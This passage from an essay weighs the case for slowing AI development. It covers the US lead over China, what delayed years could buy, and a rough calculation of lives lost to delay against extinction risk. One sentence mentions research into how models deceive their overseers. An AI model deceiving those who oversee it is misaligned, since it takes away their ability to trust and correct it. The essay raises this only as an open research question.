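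A short American slowdown would not necessarily give China the lead. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are at times 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a three-month delay would use up at most half of that lead, and less if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances. A two-year delay would eliminate it unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back. Gaining "an extra year or two" would therefore probably require either an agreement with China or effective restrictions on its access to chips.

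### What a delay buys and what it costs

Grace suspects that people treat any delay that cannot last forever as if it were no delay at all. She calls this a bad mental habit because real pressures and obstacles have finite sizes, though she says her diagnosis may be unfair. Caps that expire after a few years are easy to dismiss in this way, but if a company builds a dangerous system in 2030 instead of 2028, everyone else has two more years.

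The value of the years gained by slowing AI depends on how people use them. Researchers could study how models deceive their overseers, laboratories could make it harder to steal a model, and governments could set up inspections that do not yet exist. The public would also have longer to decide what it wants. If companies spent the time preparing for a bigger training run, the delay might achieve nothing.

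The main drawback of slowing AI is that its benefits would arrive later. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within a decade. Grace notes that future generations would lose little if such advances came slightly late, but that some people alive now would die just before they could benefit.

A rough calculation compares the two. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, while human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only those lives, the delay breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by

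60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the required reduction in risk falls to 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk below these levels has no reason on these grounds to accept a year's delay, but someone who puts it at 10% would accept the delay if it removed even a thirteenth of that risk.

The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for delay. It also leaves out AI's other benefits and the possibility that advanced AI would protect people from other catastrophes, both of which would weaken that case. More importantly, nobody can measure how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk.

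The same comparison applies to each further year. Researchers may do the most urgent work first, so the fifth year of a slowdown could reduce the risk much less than the first. People who favour a slowdown can therefore support a limit that governments renew only while another year of waiting still seems to do more good than harm, without committing to never building advanced AI.
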